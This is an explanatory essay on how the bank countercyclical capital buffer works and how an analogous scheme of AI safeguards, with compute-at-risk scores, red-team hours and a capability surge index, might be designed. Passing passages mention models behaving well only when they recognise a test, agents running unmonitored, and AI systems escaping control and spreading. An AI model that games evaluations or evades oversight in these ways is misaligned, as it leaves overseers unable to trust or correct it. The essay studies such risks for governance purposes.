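# Countercyclical safety buffers for AI: raising safeguards when signs of fragility rise

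## How the bank buffer works and what an AI version would copy

The countercyclical capital buffer is a rule that requires banks to fund themselves with more of their owners' money when lending in a country has grown unusually fast, and lets them draw down that extra money when trouble comes. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, introduced it in 2010 as part of Basel III, its reforms after the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

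A countercyclical safety buffer for AI would apply the same idea to measures that limit harm from AI systems, such as testing, access limits, monitoring or staged release. These safeguards would tighten when the AI sector as a whole showed signs of growing fragility and relax when those signs receded. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, works out one such design for the companies that build the most capable models. In finance, macroprudential regulation, which includes the bank buffer, aims at risk to a whole sector, while microprudential regulation aims at the soundness of one firm.

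### What bank capital does

A bank gets most of its money by borrowing from depositors, bondholders and other banks. The rest is its capital, which is what shareholders have paid in plus the profits the bank has kept. Capital is a source of funding, and the bank lends it out along with the money it borrows. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, therefore warn against thinking of capital as money that banks "hold" in reserve. Unlike borrowed money, capital does not have to be repaid.

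A bank with €100 of loans might fund them with €94 of borrowing and €6 of capital. If €4 of the loans go bad, the bank still has €96 of loans against €94 of debt. Its owners have lost two thirds of their stake, but the bank can repay every depositor. If €7 go bad, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

A bank does not need this cushion for ordinary defaults, because interest covers them. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank that makes a hundred £1 loans and expects five to fail has to charge a little over 5% to break even. Capital absorbs the losses that its interest rates don't account for, such as when a recession makes many borrowers default at once. A bank can add capital by keeping profits or selling new shares, as the Bank of England's *What is capital?* explains. Both are easier in good years than in bad ones.

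Regulators express capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its assets, each weighted by its risk, so a safe government bond counts for little and an unsecured business loan for much more.

### Why banks swing together

Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, describe a bank with $100 of assets, $6 of capital and a 6% capital requirement that loses $2. To get back to 6%, it can raise $2 of fresh capital or keep its remaining $4 and shrink its assets to $66.67. A $2 loss can therefore take more than $30 of lending out of the economy.

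A regulator who watches only that bank has no reason to care which route it takes, since both restore its safety. If only one bank is in trouble, healthier rivals pick up its customers, but when a shock hits most banks together, nobody is left to do so. Companies that cannot borrow then cut investment and jobs. Banks that sell the same securities at the same time also push down the price, and the cheap securities compete with new loans for the money banks have left. If a distressed mortgage security offers a return of 20%, a bank has little reason to lend to a business for much less.

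Banks could avoid this by selling shares in the slump or by building up more capital beforehand. Hanson and colleagues explain why they do neither. Once a bank's debt has lost value, much of the benefit of new money goes to its creditors, so shareholders would rather shrink the bank than pay in. During the boom, short-term debt is cheaper than equity, and a bank that takes on more of it ignores the risk to other banks, whose assets lose value if it later has to sell the same kinds of assets in a hurry. The sector ends up with too little capital even though each bank is acting in its own interest.

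A fixed percentage does not solve this. In a boom, few borrowers default and profits add to capital, so banks can lend more while still meeting the same 6%. In a slump, losses reduce their capital and they come under pressure to shrink to meet it. Regulators call a rule or habit procyclical when it loosens protection in a boom or tightens it in a slump, and so amplifies the swing. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014) describes a vicious circle in which banks restrict credit to repair their balance sheets, which deepens the downturn and weakens their balance sheets further.

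### The Basel formula

In a 2010 consultation paper, the Basel Committee treated conserving capital for use in stress and protecting the banking sector from excess credit growth as separate aims. The capital conservation buffer, a constant layer above the minimum, serves the first aim, and the countercyclical buffer serves the second. According to the Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the countercyclical buffer's main purpose is to keep credit flowing after a boom has turned. More expensive capital may also slow the boom, but the Committee counts that as a side benefit. The order of these aims matters to anyone copying the scheme, because a buffer can do its job without slowing the boom.

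The guidance gives every country the same three-step calculation, called the buffer guide. The authority first divides credit by GDP and multiplies by 100. Credit means all debt of households and non-financial companies, whoever lent the money. The definition is broad because a credit boom can hurt banks even when other lenders cause it, and because a narrow definition would encourage banks to shift lending into forms it doesn't count.

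Next the authority subtracts the ratio's long-run trend. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points. The trend comes from a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool that draws a smooth line *g* through the observed ratios *y*. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, write out what it does. It picks the line that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ [(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

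The part before the plus sign grows when the line moves away from the data, and the part after it grows when the line bends. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, the line follows the data exactly, so there is never a gap, and when λ is very high, the line is straight. Economists usually use 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle, but the Basel Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last longer. The filter is also one-sided, so the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter, since an authority has no later data when it has to decide.

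The last step turns the gap into a rate, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- gap of 2 or less: rate = 0
- gap between 2 and 10: rate = −0.625 + 0.3125 × gap
- gap of 10 or more: rate = 2.5%

The coefficients raise the rate evenly by 2.5 percentage points over the eight points between the thresholds. Suppose credit stands at 156% of GDP and the trend at 150%. The gap is 6 points, so the rate is 0.3125 × 6 − 0.625 = 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in that country, then needs an extra €1.25 billion of capital. If only 60% of its lending were there and the rest were in a country with a rate of zero, its rate would be the weighted average of 0.75%, and it would need an extra €750 million.

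The Committee chose the thresholds by studying past crises. The lower one had to be low enough for the gap to cross it two or three years before a crisis, but high enough to leave the buffer off in normal times. The early crossing was needed because banks get up to a year to raise the money. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before the major crises. The table shows the Committee's figures for Britain around the crisis that it dates to the third quarter of 2007. The last column applies the formula to the published gap.

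| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap | Guide rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31 |
| 2006 Q2 | 139.1 | 129.4 | 9.7 | 2.41 |
| 2007 Q1 | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5 |

The first signal would have come three years before the crisis, but most of the increase would have come late. With a year's notice, the jump in the second quarter of 2006 would have bound banks only from about the middle of 2007, when the crisis was starting. The trend also climbed by some 25 points in under five years, because a long boom gradually raises the trend that the formula compares it with.

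Statistical tests must settle how well the gap predicts crises in general, but the Committee's reasons for rejecting some other indicators are useful here. Property and share prices rose above trend before crises but tended to fall back well before the strain appeared, so relying on them would have meant releasing the buffer too soon. Bank losses also did badly as an indicator because they are low throughout good times, whether the expansion is mild or reckless.

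### Who decides, and when the buffer comes down

Authorities don't have to follow the formula. The European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees risk across the EU's financial system, calls this arrangement guided discretion. The authority publishes the guide every quarter as a reference, then sets the actual rate by its own judgement and explains the decision. In the EU, the actual rate moves in steps of 0.25 percentage points. Depending on the country, the central bank, a supervisor, a finance ministry or a committee decides.

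Regulators normally announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months ahead, while a cut takes effect at once. Foreign banks have to meet the local rate, up to 2.5%, on what they lend in the country, and their home authorities enforce it. Otherwise they could undercut local banks and keep the boom going. A bank whose capital drops into the buffer range keeps its licence but faces automatic limits on what it may pay out, for instance in dividends.

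Release is the authority's decision to lower the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. It matters because banks are reluctant to use a buffer while they are still required to hold it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) explains that a release lowers the level of capital at which the payout limits begin, so banks have less reason to protect themselves by shrinking. The formula is a poor guide to when to release the buffer. In the British figures, the gap was widest in early 2009, partly because GDP was falling, so a mechanical rule would have kept the buffer at its maximum at the height of the crisis. Authorities therefore watch other indicators, such as what banks pay to borrow from one another, and the European Systemic Risk Board asks them to use even more judgement in releasing the buffer than in building it up. The release should be prompt once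 losses have arrived, but it can be gradual if a boom fades without a crisis.

An authority can release a buffer only if it has already built one. Döme and Sigmund note that many countries had negative credit gaps between 2015 and 2019, so the guide pointed to zero, and little was available for release when the Covid-19 pandemic, a shock unrelated to credit, struck. Many authorities have since adopted a positive neutral rate, which keeps the buffer above zero when risks are neither low nor high, to allow for risks that the indicators miss. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had such a rate or were introducing one, with targets from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in Britain, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026),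 permit the practice but don't require it.

### What an AI version would need

Without the banking detail, the scheme has four parts, and an AI version would need its own form of each.

| Part | In banking | In an AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Credit-to-GDP gap | A measure of fragility across the AI sector |
| Rule | Formula from gap to buffer rate | A published schedule from the measure to the strictness of safeguards |
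| Authority | Central bank, supervisor, ministry or committee | A body with the power to set the level and a duty to explain it |
| Condition for loosening | Losses arrive, or risks recede | A stated test for when safeguards may relax |

The three main candidates for the indicator are race intensity, capability jumps and deployment breadth. Race intensity is the pressure developers put on one another to release sooner. A company that usually tests a finished model for eight weeks might cut this to three because a rival has announced a launch date. A capability jump is an advance well ahead of the recent pace, such as a new model that can break into a defended computer network unaided when its predecessor could only describe such attacks. Deployment breadth is how much people and organisations depend on the same systems. If hospitals, banks and power companies all run software on one model,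 a single flaw can affect all of them in the same week.

Breadth is the closest of these to credit, because it is a stock that builds up over time and determines how far a failure spreads. Race intensity is more like a fall in lending standards, which shows up in the credit gap only through its effects. The bank experience also suggests two ways an AI indicator could mislead. A count of AI accidents would probably have the same weakness as bank losses, since a year with few accidents may reflect luck rather than safety. And if capabilities grow fast but steadily, a gap from trend will stay near zero however powerful the systems become, because it measures acceleration rather than the level of capability.

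Mehta lists several safeguards that could be tightened, including limits on the tools a model may use, isolation from networks, caps on the speed of deployment, audits and independent evaluation. A coding agent that normally changes live systems by itself might need a person's approval for each change. A model still being tested internally might run only on machines with no internet connection. A new release might go to 1% of users for two weeks before anyone else gets it. An outside auditor might check a developer's security every quarter instead of once a year. Before launch, an independent team might have to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, a test previously done only by the developer's own staff.

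The rule linking the indicator to these measures would be harder to write than the Basel rule. Capital is measured in a single unit, so a regulator can require 1.25% or 1.5% and every bank knows what that means. Some AI safeguards can also be adjusted by degrees, such as weeks of testing or the share of users in a first release, but others are either on or off. A realistic schedule would probably have a few levels, each with its own set of measures. The AI authority would also depend on the companies it regulates for much of its information on testing times, unreleased models and customers' reliance on AI, whereas a central bank can calculate the credit gap from national statistics.

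Loosening needs the most care because AI safeguards differ from bank capital. It makes sense to lower a bank's capital requirement in the middle of a crisis, since losses use up its capital. An accident does not use up an AI developer's access limits or monitoring, and relaxing them then would expose more people to harm. An AI scheme can copy the gradual release, in which the authority eases requirements after the signs of fragility have receded. The scheme would have to define "receded" in advance, or developers would see every increase as permanent and fight it. The positive neutral rate is easier to copy. A solid set of safeguards in ordinary times would give some protection against a capability jump that no indicator had picked up.

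## A full design for AI developers and where the bank analogy breaks

An AI version of the bank buffer needs an indicator, a rule, an authority and a condition for loosening safeguards. Mehta's paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, develops the indicator in the most detail and the rule in the least. It is a design study without experiments, and its thresholds are illustrative, so a pilot would have to calibrate them.

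The design covers only systems that developers use internally, such as an agent that writes code for the next model. Companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it, so the most capable systems tend to run internally first. Most regulation takes effect when a product reaches the public, and even the EU's AI Act largely does not cover tools that a company never means to sell. In August 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discussed a case at the developer Anthropic in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for greater visibility into internal deployments and for mandatory incident reporting.

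The narrow scope is a drawback because deployment breadth, the closest AI counterpart to credit, builds up mostly among outside customers, whom the design would cover only in a later phase.

Besides the buffers, Mehta proposes a reporting system. Developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a standing group of experts who have a response planned, such as cutting a system off from the network. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies, such as a trick that gets past two developers' safeguards in the same period.

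In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would do the technical evaluation. Neither has the power to demand incident reports, so Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that a later law could make compulsory. Such a law seems unlikely soon. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president said in September that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

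### The three metrics

Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train it. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a system that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system the sector has built so far. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, on a scale where the most widely deployed model scores 1. Because the formula multiplies the three, a very capable model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero. Mehta sets a small minimum R for highly capable models because a developer can quickly connect them to other systems.

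Cumulative Red-Team Hours measure how thoroughly people have attacked the model to find its flaws:

CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

For each evaluator *i*, h is the number of hours, ι is a weight for independence from the developer and α is a weight for access. α is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it, 0.4 for a connection with raised usage limits and 0.2 for ordinary outside use. A low total means that nobody knows the model well, though a model with a high total can still be unsafe.

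The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves under pressure. Evaluators give it hostile prompts and long tasks, then check whether it still refuses what it should refuse, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta gives no formula for combining the results. The score can also miss bad behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only there. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that models may operate differently in tests than in use.

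Buffers should be larger when ECAR is high, the robustness score is low, or there are too few test hours. Larger buffers mean more time, money and independent audits devoted to safety, and tighter limits on what the model may do. Developers whose failure would endanger the whole sector would face higher requirements across the company, much as the largest banks do.

### Model X

Mehta works through one invented case, Model X, a research agent that about 400 of its developer's researchers use. It has lasting memory and broad access to tools, and it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's other products. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25.

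The point estimate is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵, which would keep Model X below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But the scheme uses the cautious end of each range, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the top tier. A developer that discloses less gets wider ranges and so faces stricter controls.

In Mehta's own numbers, the result seems to come from uncertainty about reach. He attributes it instead to the developer's partial disclosure of the agent's tools, which widens the range for autonomy. But if full disclosure put autonomy at exactly 0.70, the cautious estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the line. If reach were exactly 0.15 and autonomy stayed uncertain, the estimate would be about 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the line. The classification therefore depends on how an evaluator turns 400 researchers and one software pipeline into a number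 between 0 and 1.

The test hours look ample until the weights come in.

| Evaluator | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The floor for the top tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. A fully independent team with full access could close the gap in 412 hours, while the developer's own team would need 1,373. The model's robustness score is 0.62, below the floor of 0.75, because its refusals hold up against single prompts but weaken during long tasks.

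Four controls apply. The agent may write only to approved destinations outside its own environment. It loses its connection to the software pipeline until an independent auditor has checked it. The developer may not add users or tools. An independent team must test the model before anyone reconsiders its tier, and those tests add to its weighted hours.

All of this would happen in a quiet year as well as in a race. The example applies fixed thresholds to one model, so it shows the microprudential half of the scheme. The countercyclical half depends on a separate index, and the paper gives no worked example of it.

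### The Capability Surge Index

The Capability Surge Index is the recent rate of change in total ECAR across the designated developers. Two faster inputs supplement it: models crossing danger thresholds set in advance, and the speed at which scores rise on standard tests of autonomous work. Like the credit-to-GDP gap, the index would guide decisions without dictating them. Mehta concedes that the index cannot distinguish a race between companies from the ordinary spread of ideas, but replies that the credit gap cannot distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy financial growth either.

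The index uses a trailing average because, if strict rules begin at a known milestone, a developer may rush to pass it before the rules take effect, or hide that it has passed it. Averaging over the past few months makes the exact date of one release matter less. But averages react late, so Mehta adds immediate triggers. If a test shows that a model can, say, carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, controls tighten at once, whereas banks get up to a year's notice of buffer increases.

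The slope of scores on tests of autonomous work is meaningful only if every point on the scale stands for the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. For example, a rise from 40% to 50% on a test looks the same on a chart as a rise from 85% to 95%, but nobody knows whether the two are equal advances.

Mehta's case for relaxing the rules in calm periods is partly political. He expects a scheme that visibly loosens during plateaus to outlast one that only tightens, because companies and governments will tolerate it for longer. The idea is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, and a rule that can loosen also gives companies something to lobby for every quarter. The scheme also depends on plateaus occurring. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability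 index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. A scheme that began in 2024 might therefore have had little opportunity to loosen the rules.

The largest gap in the design is that it has no schedule, like the Basel formula, for converting an index value into a safeguard level, so a developer can't work out what a given surge would require. The paper also doesn't specify the length of the averaging window or the relative weight of the three inputs. A schedule might raise the floor for test hours from 1,000 to 1,500 when total ECAR grows by more than 25% in half a year, and to 2,500 when it doubles. With these invented figures, Model X's developer could see that a surge elsewhere in the sector would raise its shortfall from 412 hours to as much as 1,912.

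The index also depends on whether "rate of change" is measured in units or percentages. Suppose total ECAR goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80 units in successive half-years. The increases in units are 10, 20 and 40, so the index keeps climbing and the rules keep tightening. In percentage terms, growth is 100% each time, so the index stays flat. If the total then rises only to 96, the index drops on both measures and the rules relax, even though exposure is higher than ever. The credit gap is a more cautious measure here because it can stay wide for years after a boom stops, while the trend catches up.

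### When every developer grows at once

Another flaw in the index is that it scores autonomy and reach relative to the sector's frontier. Mehta considers this moving scale an advantage because it keeps the scores up to date. Suppose three developers each have a model that used 10²⁶ FLOP and has full autonomy. One model can affect 1,000 other systems, another 600 and the last 400, so their reach scores are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The table compares the paper's moving scale with a fixed one on which 1,000 systems always score 1.

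| Case | Systems within reach | Total ECAR, moving scale | Total ECAR, fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Every developer doubles its reach | 4,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Only the largest doubles its reach | 3,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |

The total on the moving scale doesn't change when everyone doubles, and it falls by a quarter when only the leader doubles, because the other two are then smaller relative to the leader. The index would still rise if developers used more compute, and the danger thresholds might catch a jump in capability. But the index would miss increases in how widely companies have connected their models and how freely those models act.

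The moving scale also affects single models. If the sector's most widely deployed model doubled its reach, the upper estimate for Model X's reach would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 and its cautious ECAR would fall to about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X would leave the top tier even though it had not changed. Safeguards would loosen because the sector was expanding, which makes this part of the design procyclical.

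Bank regulators have had the same problem with the extra capital they require of the largest banks. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) calculate this surcharge in two ways and apply the higher result. One method divides a bank's size and other indicators each by the totals for roughly the 75 largest banks in the world. Commenters objected that if all banks shrank by the same percentage, no bank's score would fall. The Federal Reserve kept that method to identify the banks and set a minimum surcharge, but in the other method it fixed the totals at their 2012–2013 average.

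The drawback of fixed totals is that scores rise with ordinary economic growth. The banking lobby group SIFMA, in *The Federal Reserve Should Revise the US GSIB Surcharge Methodology*, calculated that the size score of a bank with a constant market share would have risen by about 50% from 2013 to 2021 under the fixed method and not at all under the relative one. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes to adjust the fixed figures each year for economic growth and inflation. In 2015 the Federal Reserve warned that such an adjustment could raise scores in a recession, when banks can least afford it.

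An AI scheme could fix the scale at a base year with fewer drawbacks than a bank scheme. For banks, general growth is mostly noise that regulators want to remove, but growth in the number of systems that AI models can affect is much of what the index should measure. Reach scores would then rise above 1, and the coordinator would have to revise the scale occasionally, for instance if customers became better at isolating faulty models. It should not adjust the scale for the growth of the AI sector, since that would reintroduce the original flaw.

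### Gaming and other failures

Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail and considers gaming of the metrics the most important. Banks have long gamed theirs. Many are allowed to use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, and some chose assumptions that made their assets look safer. The latest Basel rules therefore stop a bank's own figure from falling below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. The AI counterpart would be a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach. Developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors would check the inputs.

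The incentive would be strong, because an upper estimate for reach of 0.19 instead of 0.25 would take Model X out of the top tier. A developer could also pad its test hours, since its own team could meet the floor of 1,000 with about 3,330 hours and no outside testers. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier testing, which would help, though someone would have to judge what counts as new.

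| Failure | How it could happen | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by industry | Companies hire former officials and shape the wording of rules | Waiting periods for officials, disclosure of meetings, in-house experts |
| Abuse by the state | A government uses safety reports for surveillance or to punish a developer | Legal limits on the data, court review, expiry dates |
| Barriers to small developers | Only large companies can afford to comply | Requirements in proportion to capability, grants, free software |
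| Gaps between countries | Some countries stay out and become havens | Shared minimum standards, mutual recognition, export controls |
| Hidden work | Strict rules slow research or push it underground | Rules for frontier projects and major compute providers only |
| Racing to milestones | Developers hurry past a threshold or conceal progress | Trailing averages, gradual increases, audits and penalties |

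Two of these conflict. An agency needs deep access and its own experts to keep companies from misleading it, but the same access makes it more dangerous under a hostile government. Mehta treats abuse by the state as a serious limitation of any central coordinator, and notes that a later government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily.

### Where AI developers differ from banks

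An auditor can verify a bank's capital by checking its loans against the borrowers' records and its deposits against the customers', but has no comparable way to verify an autonomy score of 0.70. Mehta accepts this and answers that risk-weighted assets are also estimates, which have proved useful because banks must document them and outsiders review them. This is a fair defence of imperfect numbers in general. However, a bank regulator who doubts a risk weight can check it against how many similar loans later defaulted, while there are no such records of AI failures for calibrating autonomy and reach scores.

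*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and set January dates for control standards. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Auditors will also depend heavily on what each company shows them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, notes that Anthropic's report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own tests and internal monitoring.

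Banks also have lenders and investors who reassess them every day. When a bank looks weak, it pays more to borrow. Mehta finds no equivalent for AI developers. Even if a developer's shares trade publicly, their price reflects expected profit, which may rise when the company cuts its testing time. The coordinator would have to rely on reports and audits instead of prices, and these arrive more slowly.

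Credit cycles last years, while Mehta estimates that AI capability cycles last weeks to quarters, so he proposes both a short averaging window and immediate triggers. A short window makes the index volatile. With five developers of equal weight, a single company that doubled its ECAR would raise the total by 20%. But some AI safeguards take much less time to put in place than bank capital does. A developer can cut an agent off from the internet in an afternoon, and ten independent testers with full access could complete Model X's 412 missing hours in about a week. It would be harder to find ten such testers at short notice while every other developer is also looking for them.

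The most serious difference is that AI has no lender of last resort. If buffers fail in a banking crisis, the central bank can lend almost without limit. Nobody has a comparable tool against an AI system that has escaped control and spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a worldwide internet shutdown and AI tools built for the purpose. That researchers are considering such measures suggests how poor the fallbacks are. Mehta concludes that this makes preventive safeguards more important. The argument supports strong protection in ordinary times and counts against relaxing it whenever progress slows.

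Mehta imagines a reviewer combining these points to object that the scheme would look like bank regulation but lack the conditions that make it work, and so would give false assurance. He replies that he is copying the function of the bank rules, and that the metrics are to be tested in a pilot and rejected if necessary. This reply is honest, but it postpones the question of whether the scheme would give false assurance. The pilot would run exercises simulating events such as a theft by an insider or a capability surge at several developers, and would measure how fast people sort reports and adopt fixes.

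Exercises of this kind are feasible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency with a simulated committee of senior US security officials. Such exercises can reveal slow or confused responses, but they cannot show whether the Capability Surge Index rises before real trouble, because the organisers script the trouble.

### What an AI authority could release

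An AI accident does not use up access limits or monitoring the way losses use up bank capital. In Mehta's design, the rules relax only when the index falls, and there is no equivalent to releasing a bank buffer during a crisis.

Some AI safeguards could still be released in a crisis, but only if they are reserves that an incident uses up and the authority could let them run down for a while without leaving people worse off.

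Testing capacity fits the bank analogy best. A developer might have to keep 1,000 hours of independent testers' time booked but unused, and 2,000 when the index is high. If a serious flaw then came to light, the testers might spend 1,500 hours looking for related flaws and checking the repair. The authority would lower the requirement to 500 so that the developer didn't have to save testers' time just to comply. Mehta's Cumulative Red-Team Hours cannot serve this purpose because they measure work already done. The reserve could also be smaller than it looked if five developers had booked the same testing firm and one flaw affected them all, because they would be sharing one reserve.

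Response teams could also serve as a reserve. A team that can work around the clock for a week has limited hours, and it has to stop other work to use them. Somani and colleagues advise developers to write and practise escalation plans, but find no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, an authority could not say when the reserve was available. China's emergency law, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes as a foundation for AI policy, divides a response into preparedness, warning, rescue and reconstruction. A reserve scheme could use the reconstruction phase to set a date for rebuilding the reserve.

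The ability to roll back, or replace a faulty model with an earlier version, is only partly a reserve, because restoring the old version doesn't use it up. A rollback does use spare computing capacity, which the developer must keep free so that customers such as hospitals can switch over without interruption. Rolling back also wouldn't affect copies that had already left the company or remove a flaw that both versions shared.

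Governments would hold other reserves. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends stockpiles of protective equipment against biological threats and technical support for the operators of critical infrastructure. Both behave much like bank capital, since an outbreak uses up masks and a wave of cyberattacks uses up engineers' time. Developers could fund these reserves through a levy that rose with the index, so their contributions would be countercyclical even if the stockpile was not.

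No one knows how large any of these reserves should be. The Basel Committee could look at past banking crises when it set its thresholds. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, finds that very little work addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control. A requirement of 1,000 or 2,000 hours is a guess until someone has estimated how many testers, engineers or spare computers a serious incident would require.

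## Theoretical models of booms, races and the response to a trigger

A rule that tightens in good times makes sense only if companies have a reason to be less careful than they should be, and to fall further short in a boom. Economists explain both with externalities, which are harms that a decision imposes on people who have no say in it. Models of AI races include the same kind of harm, but they lead to different conclusions about when a rule should tighten.

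### Why private caution falls short

Suppose ten banks each own €100 of the same bonds, and one has borrowed so heavily that in a bad year it must sell €20 of them quickly. If the sale pushes the price down by 1%, the other nine banks lose €1 each, or €9 in total. Hanson and colleagues noted that a bank ignores such losses to others when it borrows. In a boom, these losses grow faster than the banks' holdings. If each bank owns €150 of the bonds and a forced sale of €30 pushes the price down by 1.5%, the other nine lose about €20 in total, more than double the earlier loss, though holdings have grown by only half.

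*Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards* (Kashyap and Stein, 2004) focuses on the cost of bank failures rather than on fire sales. Deposit insurers and other financial companies bear part of that cost. A regulator could make failures very rare by requiring a lot of capital, but banks would then turn away sound borrowers. Kashyap and Stein argue that the right balance depends on the state of the economy. In good times capital is plentiful, and the regulator might aim for a 0.1% chance that a bank fails within a year. In a recession capital is scarce and each extra euro required prevents more good loans, so the regulator should accept a higher chance, such as 0.5%. The requirement might drop from 8% of risk-weighted assets to 6%.

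A prudent bank would build some buffer anyway, but it has to choose the size before it knows how bad the next recession will be, and a recession is almost by definition worse than expected. Kashyap and Stein compare the bank to a person who saves sensibly and still has to cut spending after a serious illness. A regulator, however, can set the requirement after seeing how scarce capital has become.

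Lowering capital requirements in a slump has a drawback, because capital also restrains each bank's own risk-taking. Repullo and Suarez modelled this trade-off. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (2013), they describe Basel III as a compromise between those who accept procyclicality as a necessary evil and those who want to correct it.

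The harm that borrowing does to others therefore grows in a banking boom, and capital becomes scarce in the slump. The case for a countercyclical AI rule depends on whether anything similar happens in an AI race.

### A simple model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who finishes first more than skimping on safety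 does.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.4. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win by dropping most of its precautions. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, so that even a follower with no precautions could only draw level. The chance of disaster is then 60%, although the leader would have preferred to be careful.

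The table applies the paper's formulas to all possible capabilities when µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all raise the risk here. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little on average from cutting corners, while one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more to gain. The ranking of the last two columns can reverse when µ and enmity are both low. For example, with two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

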